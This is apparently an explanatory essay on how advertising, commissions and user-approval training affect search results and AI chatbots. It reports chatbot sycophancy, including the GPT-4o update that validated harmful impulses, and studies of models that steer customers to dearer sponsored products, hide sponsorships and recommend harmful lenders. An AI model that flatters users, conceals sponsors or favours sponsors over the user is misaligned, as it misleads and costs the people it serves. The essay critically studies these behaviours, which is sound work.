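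If the FTC proves this part of its case, the evidence would be stronger than the evidence against Google, because it would show that Amazon chose to accept worse results for more income. Amazon also had a better design available, since it had already been running its store with fewer ads. The court would still need to see how shoppers responded to irrelevant ads. Amazon earns a commission on many of the sales in its store, so it loses commissions when ads stop shoppers from finding products. Its own experiments should show how much it lost.

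A second FTC suit, which 22 states joined in August 2026, alleges that Amazon secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion by manipulating how it set ad prices, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. This would harm sellers but would not by itself make the search results less relevant.

### Bad results that searchers blame on ads

Many complaints about search quality concern the unpaid results. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) tracked 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year, starting in late 2022. It looked for pages with affiliate links, which earn the page's owner a commission when a reader clicks through and buys something. Only a small share of product reviews on the web used these links, but most of the reviews in the search results did. Pages with more affiliate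 links tended to have simpler text, and all three engines let through large spam campaigns.

The study measures how well publishers could climb the rankings in 2022 and 2023. It doesn't measure advertising on the results page, and the commissions it tracks go to the publishers, mostly from Amazon's affiliate programme. Google could have a financial interest in these publishers' pages, because it also sells ads on other companies' websites and keeps part of the income, but Bevendorff and colleagues did not test whether that affected the ranking. Comparing the three engines can't settle this either, because all of them sell ads. The simplest explanation is that publishers with money at stake work hard to imitate whatever the ranking rewards, which would also be a problem for a search engine without advertising.

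### When a search engine showed fewer ads

The best direct test of how search ads affect users had results favourable to the ads. *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?* (Sahni and Zhang, 2020) analyses a 2017 experiment on an unnamed, widely used US search engine, covering 3.3 million users and 147,273 advertisers. For two months, half the users saw the normal page. For the other half, the engine raised the score an ad needed to appear in the main column, which moved about 17% of main-column ads to the side of the page. Unpaid results moved up to fill the gaps.

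People who saw fewer ads used the search engine less, which suggests that ads were not only a nuisance. The table shows the difference between the normal page and the page with fewer ads.

| Measure | Normal page compared with fewer ads |
|---|---|
| Ads in the main column | +20% |
| Clicks on ads | +4.2% |
| Clicks on unpaid results | −0.8% |
| Searches per user | +2.5% |
| Search engine's revenue | +4.3% to +14.6% |

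After the Bing bug, a rise in searches should make anyone suspicious, because users who can't find something search again. Three other results make that explanation unlikely here:

- Sessions per user rose as well, and a failed search does not raise those.
- The additional searches came at least a day after the additional ad clicks, and the difference lasted after the experiment ended. That looks like people returning because an earlier visit went well.
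- The effect was larger among users who had previously used the engine to look for a competing one. They could switch most easily, so they should have been the first to leave a page that annoyed them.

The experiment moved only the lowest-scoring ads in the main column, so it shows that those ads were worth having in 2017. It doesn't show whether users would welcome twice as many, or what would happen without any ads. Ads may help users in small numbers but harm them in large numbers, like the tempting posts in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The sample also left out frequent users, because a coding error kept the engine from randomly assigning them to the two groups. Search engines have also changed since then, and Google, for example, has begun to place ads in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search.

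Within those limits, the result contradicts the simple form of Brin and Page's warning, because the more profitable page was also the one people came back to.

### What an ad can tell a searcher

Brin and Page allowed for one kind of useful ad, from a company with something "genuinely new" to offer. Sahni and Zhang explain their result in a similar way. Search engines rank a website partly by how many other sites link to it, and a good new site needs time to collect links, so its owner knows that it is good before the links show it.

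A business that knows how many of its visitors become customers can use that knowledge when it bids for ads. Suppose 10% of the people who click on a new plumber's ad hire the plumber, who makes $60 on each job. The plumber can pay up to $6 a click without losing money. A plumber who also makes $60 a job, but whose site puts off all but 1% of visitors, can pay only 60 cents. The auction then ranks the better plumber higher, using information that the search engine could not have collected by counting links.

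The traffic in the experiment fits this account. With the normal number of ads, the newest tenth of websites received 10% more visits. Ads also did more to bring people back in states where more local businesses had recently set up websites, and on searches where the unpaid results had attracted few clicks or kept leading to the same site. Ads therefore helped most where the unpaid results were least useful, which is encouraging for searchers but also means that an operator with weak unpaid results has more to gain from selling ads.

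A bid measures what a click is worth to the advertiser, which may differ from its value to the searcher. A dishonest plumber who is hired by 1% of visitors but overcharges each by $1,000 can pay $10 a click and outbid the other two. The search engine's estimate of how many people will click doesn't account for this, because people click before they know how the job will turn out. Sahni and Zhang measured whether people returned to the search engine. This should reflect bad experiences that users trace to an ad, but not those they never recognise.

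Ads may also be less informative on shopping sites than in general search engines. Companies write their own search ads, so a new firm can say what makes it different, whereas shopping sites often just move a seller's ordinary listing to a better position. Evidence on how people respond to sponsored listings is mixed. Nair and Sahni (2016) found that restaurants attracted more business when a listing site showed them in clearly labelled ads. By contrast, *Online consumers shy away from sponsored product listings, study finds* (2023) describes research on large shopping platforms, where shoppers tended to avoid products marked as sponsored, apparently taking the label as a sign that the seller had paid for a position the product would not have earned.

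## Chatbots trained on user approval

ChatGPT users can rate its answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and its developer, OpenAI, has used these ratings in training. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want good ratings, because people who like a chatbot keep using it and may pay for a subscription. But people give good ratings for reasons other than accuracy, such as being agreed with. Training on approval can therefore produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

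### From a thumbs-up to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then trains the model on good answers written by people or by other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of "reward signals" rates them, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses how much each signal counts, much as a social media company sets the weights in its feed.

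Ratings can also come from people the company pays. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict which they would prefer. Its predictions then serve as a reward signal for far more answers than people could read.

Ratings are good evidence when the rater can check the answer. Someone whose code crashes will rightly press thumbs-down, but someone who asks whether it was fair to skip a friend's wedding can report only whether they liked the reply. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of training on human feedback, notes that assuming the user is right is an easy way to seem helpful. It cites an experiment in which models became much worse at simple arithmetic after the user claimed that 1 + 1 = 956446.

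A simple invented model shows how approval changes what the training favours. A user makes a claim that has a probability r of being right, and the chatbot can agree or disagree. The accuracy signal pays 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. Users can't check, so they approve of agreement with probability a and of disagreement with a lower probability d, whatever the truth. Approval counts w times as much as accuracy. Agreeing then earns r + wa on average and disagreeing earns (1 − r) + wd, so the training favours agreement whenever

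r > 1/2 − w(a − d)/2.

If approval has no weight in training, the chatbot learns to agree with claims that are more likely right than wrong. Suppose that 80% of users approve of agreement, 40% approve of disagreement, and w, the weight on approval relative to accuracy, is 1. The chatbot then learns to agree with any claim that has more than a 30% chance of being right. At w = 2 the threshold is 10%, and at w = 2.5 the chatbot agrees with everything. Because w is a ratio, weakening the accuracy signal has the same effect as strengthening the approval signal.

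### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o that ran ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and, by OpenAI's account, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who asked for them while pretending to have an eating disorder.

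OpenAI finished the release on Friday and had decided by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called that post "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one that followed on 2 May (Willison, 2025).

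According to the second account, the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the invented model, this is a rise in w. OpenAI did not disclose how much weight it gave the clicks or what the primary signal measured, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the clicks.

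OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some disliked the change in tone and style, and some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the launch process |

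The testers were uneasy about the update, but the company launched it because users liked it. The company later called that decision "the wrong call".

The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups should do well in a trial that counts them. The testers' judgment was the only check in the table that didn't depend on users' approval or on a test OpenAI had written in advance.

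OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try updates early, and announce even small updates. OpenAI had also promised in its first post to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and to offer several default personalities. A choice of personalities helps people who dislike flattery, but those who enjoy it can presumably keep it.

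### Approval, growth and what OpenAI says it measures

OpenAI acknowledged in its posts that it trained on user approval and launched the update because of that approval, and a company has little reason to invent such an admission. The press has also reported the stronger claim that targets for growth or retention drove the update. This is plausible, since the trial looked at usage patterns, but neither post mentions such a target. The posts are also consistent with OpenAI having mistaken approval for quality, much as the company in Kleinberg and colleagues' model mistakes reading time for value.

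OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks and cares more about whether people finish what they came to do. It adds that less time in the product often means the product worked. It also says that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and that people whom ChatGPT helps will want to subscribe long term.

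This rules out the measures that feeds have traditionally maximised, but not retention, which matters more to a business that sells subscriptions (ChatGPT has since started showing ads too). Retention is a safe target only if people stop coming back to a chatbot that flatters them.

ChatGPT kept growing after OpenAI withdrew the flattering version. In August 2025, Willison quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, saying that the service was about to reach 700 million weekly users, up from 500 million at the end of March. Nobody outside the company knows how much faster, if at all, it would have grown with the flattering version. OpenAI clearly had a more accurate design available, because it returned to the one it had just replaced.

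### People trust the chatbot that takes their side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 chatbot models endorse what users have done. The models, listed in a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and seven open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. The tests ran from March to August 2025.

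The study's headline result is that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, though the gap appears to be in percentage points. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, while the models averaged about 87%, a gap of 48 points. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on the study, also treats the figure as percentage points and gives 94% for the highest-scoring model, one of Meta's Llama family.

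In one case, someone asked whether they were wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors to such parks are supposed to take their rubbish home. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

The 87% covers only answers that clearly took a side. The typical model did so on 885 of the 3,027 requests, so roughly a quarter of all its answers openly endorsed the user and about 4% openly disapproved. Cheng and colleagues also counted the other answers in different ways and report that the models still endorsed users far more than people did.

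Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. When the models had to give a one-word verdict, they sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The human rate is zero only because of how the posts were chosen, but a model that followed the community's norms would still have scored close to zero. On statements describing harmful, deceptive or illegal acts, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

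Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how such answers affect readers. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the estimated effect of the supportive version, measured on roughly seven-point scales.

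| Participant's rating | Scenario, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | Scenario, labelled AI or human (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Would come back with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

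Participants rated advice lower when they believed it came from an AI, but neither that belief nor a warm tone changed how much the advice influenced them.

In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Given this harsh alternative, the preference for the supportive chatbot doesn't rule out that people would like a fair-minded adviser best. The study had no neutral version, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The live chat also can't show that people became less accurate, since nobody knew who had been at fault. The scenarios are better evidence of a loss of accuracy. What people say after one conversation about using the chatbot again may not match what they do.

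*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a smaller experiment in which Braden Hall and William Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a popular model without special instructions. People enjoyed the agreeing chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The unmodified model had about the same effect as the agreeing one, which suggests that the flattering condition in Cheng and colleagues' experiments is close to what people ordinarily get.

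This preference makes flattery profitable. If people do what they say they will, a company that compares two versions by how many users return will pick the more flattering one. Users won't object, because they can't easily detect the flattery. Participants described the supportive chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. The April update was unusual because it was so effusive that people complained within days. Milder flattery could raise retention for years without anyone complaining.

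It is unproven whether chatbot companies' revenue models already make their chatbots less accurate. *Characterizing the spiral* cites research by Moore and colleagues in which chatbots' endorsement of users' delusions was associated with longer conversations, but people with delusions may talk for longer anyway. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion chatbots, treats harms inferred only from a company's incentives as hypotheses to test.

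Flattery is easy to reduce, at least in simulation. Lee reports that when researchers at Georgia Tech added an instruction not to simply agree, replies that went along with delusions fell by 73.8%. The problem for the operator is that users might prefer the flattering replies.

### Why tests reward a guess

A chatbot can also please people by answering when it should admit that it doesn't know. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

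Some of these errors begin when the model learns to predict text. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model can only memorise such facts, and it memorises rare ones badly. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong at this stage.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Each knows 60 of the answers and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. On average, the model that guesses gets 8 more right and scores 68, with 32 errors. The model that admits ignorance makes no errors but scores 60, so it ranks lower.

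Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence c that answers can then expect

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

points, which is positive only if c is above t. Like the Brier score, this makes honesty the best strategy.

| Threshold | Points lost per wrong answer | Model that guesses | Model that admits ignorance |
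|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 36 | 60 |
| 75% | 3 | −28 | 60 |
| 90% | 9 | −220 | 60 |

Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score below a passable answer containing a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main tests are scored. They think adding more hallucination tests would achieve little, because a model that did well on those would still fall behind on the leaderboards that people watch.

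The mathematics is sound, but it describes a model that tries to maximise its test score, and it doesn't show how far companies train their models to do that. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, so the argument is partly an admission, but it also shifts blame towards the people who write the tests. A company can penalise wrong answers in its own training whatever the leaderboards do. The link to income is also indirect. Companies advertise their scores, so a lower rank could lose them customers, but the paper doesn't measure this.

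### Would people leave a chatbot that often admits ignorance?

An obvious objection to the remedy is commercial, since people go to a chatbot for answers and can try another if it often declines to give them. As with flattery, users judge a chatbot by the failures they can see. In an invented example, one chatbot answers all of a user's 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, and the user notices 5 of the errors. A second chatbot declines the 25 questions it is least sure of and gets only 2 of the rest wrong. The user sees 25 refusals and perhaps one error. The second chatbot made a tenth as many errors, but to the user it seems to have failed about five times as often.

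The less a chatbot knows, the more questions it would have to decline to avoid wrong answers. SimpleQA tests models on short factual questions that are hard for them. In an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card, its safety report on the model, OpenAI reported an accuracy of 44% and a hallucination rate of 52% for the then-current version of GPT-5, which leaves about 4% of questions declined. With one point off for each wrong answer, it would have scored −8 out of 100, while a program that always replies "I don't know" would score 0. If it had declined every question it got wrong, it would have answered only 44% of them. Few people would accept that from a product they pay for, though ordinary questions are easier than SimpleQA's.

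Kalai and colleagues don't test whether users would leave. There are reasons to think the loss would be smaller than it first appears:

- A chatbot can express doubt without refusing. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, and "sometime in autumn" would have been both true and useful.
- It can look the answer up. Searching the web reduces hallucinations, although the scoring still rewards a guess when the search fails.
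- Customers differ in what an error costs them. A law firm may gladly pay for a tool that declines doubtful questions, while someone settling a pub argument wants a best guess. If the operator lets customers set the threshold, one model can serve both.

The objection is therefore strongest for free, general-purpose chatbots, where users can easily switch and rarely check what they are told.

### Figures for current models

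OpenAI's published error rates have fallen. According to Aigazine's summary of OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. Its responses had at least one major error 5.8% of the time, down from 8.8% and 7.3% for the earlier models. The prompts were meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and another AI model with web access graded the answers.

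OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults on 6 August, compares them with GPT-5.5 Instant on prompts chosen because models tend to get them wrong. The table shows roughly how much the rate of factual errors fell.

| Prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol (paying users) | GPT-5.6 Luna (free and Go users) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that rely heavily on facts | 60% | 30% |
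| Conversations in which users had flagged factual errors | 60% | 30% |
| Difficult medical, legal and financial questions | 60% | over 60% |

These are large improvements, but OpenAI warns that the error rates on such prompts don't show how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use. The rates also can't be compared with the GPT-5.2 figures, which come from different prompts. Free users get the smaller improvement on everyday factual questions.

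Sycophancy is harder to track. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI said it had made significant advances in "minimizing sycophancy". The August 2026 card has no section on it, although OpenAI had promised to make sycophancy tests part of its launch process, so readers can't tell how the new defaults did on any such tests. The closest measure is for emotional reliance in long simulated conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with OpenAI's policy 96.1% of the time, against 98.9% for its predecessor, a difference that OpenAI doesn't consider statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) opens with seven points about the launch's safety, on matters such as cyberattacks, misaligned actions and monitoring. None is about flattery or factual errors.

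Independent testers still find the problem. *'Sycophantic by design'* (BusinessGreen, November 2026) reported a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established climate facts when users pushed back. Cheng and colleagues' rates remain the most detailed, but the labs have since replaced the commercial models that Cheng's team tested. The team published its data and code, so repeating the test on each new model would be straightforward.

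## Advertising and commissions in AI assistants

Flattery earns an operator money only if it keeps customers, and subscriptions are only one way that AI assistants make money. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income for the company: consumer subscriptions, business products, fees from developers who use its models, and advertising, which began in February 2026. An assistant that helps people shop could also earn commissions on their purchases.

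### Which way the money pushes

The table shows how each kind of income could change an answer if the operator did nothing to prevent it. These effects are inferred from incentives, and researchers have tested only some of them.

| Income | The operator earns more when | Possible effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | Customers renew | More of whatever brings people back, including flattery |
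| Usage charges | The model reads and writes more text | Longer answers |
| Advertising | A conversation suits an ad and the user clicks on it | More talk of things to buy, and kinder treatment of sponsors |
| Commissions | The user buys, especially something expensive | Dearer products, and buying instead of waiting |

Usage charges encourage longer answers, while subscriptions encourage shorter ones. Suppose a developer pays $10 per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A 500-token answer then costs half a cent, and one twice as long costs a cent. A subscriber pays the same for both, so the operator spends more on computing for the longer answer and earns nothing extra. Developers can also easily notice padding on their bills and switch to a terser model.

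A sponsor's influence is hard to notice because the user never sees the answer the assistant would have given without it. The influence may also involve no recommendation. For example, an assistant could leave a question slightly unsettled, since a reader with a full answer has less reason to click. Brin and Page described a similar problem in a search engine that left an airline's homepage out of the results for the airline's name while the airline was paying for an ad on that search.

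Advertising brings OpenAI little per person so far. At the end of August it was earning $1 billion a year from ads, and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, which comes to less than a dollar a year each. The average was higher for users who saw ads, since many others paid for a plan without them or lived in countries that didn't have them yet. By comparison, a US subscriber to ChatGPT Go, the cheapest paid plan, pays $96 a year, and Facebook's ads were worth about $22 a year for each participant in Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI has a lot of room to increase its ad income, and the temptation to let that income affect answers would grow with it.

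### Ads below the answer

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, published on 16 January 2026, set out five principles. Ads would support the company's mission of wider access, would not influence answers, and would not give advertisers access to conversations. Users would be able to turn off personalisation or pay for a plan without ads. Under the fifth, OpenAI repeated that it does not optimise for time spent and said it puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

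OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February with logged-in US adults on the Free and Go plans. According to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have interacted with. Labelled ads appear below the answer. OpenAI said it would not show ads to users it believed were under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health and politics. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer free messages a day.

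Within six weeks, ChatGPT's advertising business was earning revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year from over 600 advertisers, according to Reuters figures in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* describes the business as of 21 October.

| Date in 2026 | Where ads ran | Advertisers | Annual pace of revenue |
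|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | US | – | – |
| Late March | US, with three more countries announced | Over 600 | Over $100 million |
| 31 August | Over 40 countries | Tens of thousands | $1 billion |
| 21 October | 89 countries | Over 100,000 since launch | Not stated |

OpenAI has already loosened some of its limits on where ads appear. At launch, ads did not appear to logged-out users, in temporary chats or after ChatGPT had generated an image, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*. By May, US advertisers could reach logged-out users, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. This broke no promise, because OpenAI had described its first limits as rules for the test, but it had said that ChatGPT's answers would always remain independent.

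The way advertisers pay has also changed. By August, advertisers in most campaigns either paid per click or let OpenAI's system aim for a result such as a purchase. OpenAI therefore has a financial interest in what users do after reading an answer, and it collects data on which ads lead to sales. That data is useful for choosing ads, but there would be a risk if OpenAI also used it to train the model that writes the answers, as it once did with thumbs-up clicks. The independence rule, as written, forbids this.

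### Checking the independence rule

OpenAI's rule is that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." In March, the company reported that advertising had not affected its measures of users' trust, but it did not publish the figures. Trust is a poor test of whether OpenAI follows the rule, because people who can't tell when a chatbot is flattering them would presumably find it just as hard to spot a slight preference for a sponsor.

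The rule covers what an answer says about a product, but it's less clear whether it covers how often ChatGPT brings up products. OpenAI told advertisers that 20% of weekly users show "commercial intent", according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*. The other 80% are worth much less to advertisers. An assistant that more often followed advice on back pain with an offer to compare office chairs would create more places for ads without favouring any sponsor or necessarily keeping people on the site longer.

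An outsider could test part of the rule by asking the same shopping questions from Free accounts with ads on and with ads off, then counting how often the answers name companies that are advertising. Both kinds of account presumably run the same model. Paid accounts have a different default model, so they wouldn't be a fair comparison. ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the test would need many questions. Detecting a rise from 3% to 4% in how often advertisers are named would take roughly 5,000 answers from each group.

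This test would miss any influence that came through training, because both accounts would use the same biased model. To detect that influence, a researcher would need records of how often ChatGPT recommended a company before and after it began advertising, and the same records for similar companies that never advertised. Even a clear rise might have another cause, since a company that starts advertising often improves its website at the same time. Only OpenAI can show directly what goes into the training.

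*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that when researchers prompted models to include ads in their answers, the models' scores fell by roughly 2% on certain standard tests. The tests measure general ability, so this small loss doesn't show whether the advice about the advertised products was fair. The result is also weak evidence about ChatGPT, where the ads sit outside the answer.

### Fifty thousand shopping questions

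The largest outside count of ChatGPT ads comes from SE Ranking, a firm that sells tools for tracking how visible companies are in search engines and chatbots. On 23 July 2026, the firm put 50,006 commercial prompts to ChatGPT in the US. ChatGPT showed an ad on 25.94% of them, always a single ad below the answer (Deda 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*).

| Measure | ChatGPT | Google's AI Mode |
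|---|---|---|
| Prompts with an ad | 25.9% | 29.5% |
| Healthcare prompts with an ad | 28.7% | 2.6% |
| Ads whose advertiser's site was a source for the answer | 3.6% | 11.5% |
| Ads whose exact page was a source for the answer | 0.09% | 1.95% |

The advertiser's site was among the cited sources in only 3.63% of cases, and its name appeared in only 4.44% of answers. Low rates are expected if the rule holds, but they are weak evidence for it because nobody knows how often ChatGPT would have cited the same companies if they had not paid. The ads made no difference if that rate would have been 3.6%, but they more than tripled it if it would have been 1%.

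Poor matching also keeps the overlap down. Deda estimates that one ad in seven was no more relevant to its prompt than a randomly chosen ad. For example, ChatGPT showed an ad for a Texas electricity company below an answer about subscribing to a New Jersey newspaper. No answer about newspapers would cite that company, whatever the rule. As matching improves, advertisers will more often be companies that deserve a place in the answer, so the overlap should rise even if every answer stays independent.

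SE Ranking could make a better comparison with its data by checking whether a company appears in more answers when its ad is showing, since the same question can produce an ad in one session and none in another. Its sample is large enough for that.

The healthcare figure seems to conflict with OpenAI's promise to keep ads away from health topics during the test. OpenAI may have relaxed the rule, or it may not count a question about which product to buy as a conversation about health. The News & Politics category, where ads appeared on 28.76% of prompts, included many questions about newspaper subscriptions. Deda counted ads by category and did not check each prompt against OpenAI's policy, so the figures don't show that OpenAI broke the rule.

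### Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

Google extended its search advertising to AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by that December. In AI Mode, 71% of the ads in SE Ranking's earlier count appeared in side-by-side pairs. Advertisers' sites appeared among AI Mode's sources three times as often as among ChatGPT's, but that doesn't show that Google favours them, because a company that is good at attracting visitors from Google is likely to be good both at buying ads and at getting its pages cited.

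Microsoft also shows ads in its Copilot assistant. Anthropic keeps its Claude chatbot free of advertising, which removes the reason to please sponsors but leaves the company dependent on subscriptions and usage charges. Anthropic can't guarantee that every assistant built on Claude is free of sponsors, because a travel site that pays to use the model, for example, can tell it which airlines to favour.

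### A travel assistant with sponsors

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests what a model does when the company running it tells it about a sponsor. The experiments cover 23 models from seven companies or model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They do not cover ChatGPT's ads, which OpenAI selects separately and places below the answer.

In the main experiment, the model played an assistant on a flight-booking website. Its instructions named three airlines, chosen at random for each trial, as sponsors. In one version, it was told to "prioritize displaying" their flights, and in another to guide customers towards them. A third version stated that company guidelines recommended favouring them. A customer asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai. The options were two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500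 to $699.

Wu and colleagues derived seven kinds of conflict from the linguist Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, such as being truthful and relevant, and from US advertising law. Three experiments covered all seven.

| Situation | What would serve the company | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar products, and the sponsor's costs more | Recommend the dearer one | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time |
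| The user asks to buy from a company that isn't a sponsor | Bring up the sponsor | Every model did, in 31% to 100% of replies depending on the model and customer |
| The model describes both products | Flatter the sponsor's | From never to 97% of the replies that mentioned it |
| The model mentions a sponsor | Keep the sponsorship quiet | 65% of the time on average |
| The sponsor's product has a drawback, here its price | Leave the drawback out | 21% of the time on average |
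| The user asks for help with a task the model can do | Send the user to a paid service | All ten models tested did the task, but seven sometimes also promoted a service |
| The sponsor's product is likely to harm the user | Recommend it anyway | Nine of ten models did so at least 60% of the time |

The figures for framing, hidden sponsorship and hidden prices count only replies that mentioned the sponsor's flight. Most of the price hiding came from older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, so fact-checking each reply would not have caught the harm, which came from what the models mentioned and what they left out.

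Among the newest models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the more expensive flight 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus was also the only model that almost never recommended payday lenders, which charge very high rates for short loans, to a customer in financial trouble. But when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it failed to disclose the sponsorship in at least 95% of cases.

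### Obedience or a conflict of interest?

One objection is that the models were simply following instructions, as a shop assistant does when a manager says to promote certain brands. Customers of a travel site may also expect it to have partners. Wu and colleagues answer that their instructions encouraged the models to favour sponsors without requiring it, so the results show how each model resolves the conflict by default. The large differences between models support this answer, since simply following instructions would have produced similar rates across models.

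The answer is less convincing about the size of the effect, because the experiment had no condition without sponsors. It therefore doesn't show how often a model would have suggested the more expensive flight anyway. A model would probably do so rarely when the schedules are alike, but it might for a customer who seems rich.

Wu and colleagues also told the models to act only in the customer's interest. Many then recommended the sponsor less often, though few stopped altogether. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. An operator therefore can't assume that such an instruction will work, and would have to test it on the model it uses. Companies have since replaced even the newest of these models, so the individual scores are out of date.

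### Dearer flights for richer customers

Each customer had a short description, such as a neurosurgeon or a fast-food worker. The models recommended the more expensive flight to well-off customers 64.1% of the time and to poorer customers 48.6% of the time. When the models reasoned before answering, the rate rose by 17.5 percentage points for well-off customers and fell by 9 points for poorer ones, though the fall could be due to chance.

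One possible reason a model would recommend the sponsored flight to a rich customer is that overpaying hurts them less. Wu and colleagues model the cost to the user as the price divided by the user's wealth. The sponsored flight costs about $750 more, which is 15% of the savings of someone with $5,000 but 0.4% for someone with $200,000. The rich customer still gets nothing for the extra $750.

The comparison mixes income with the customers' circumstances. The well-off customers were going to a concert, a holiday or a professional retreat, while the poorer ones were dealing with a landlord, a sick friend or a family emergency. A model might have been gentler with people in trouble regardless of their income.

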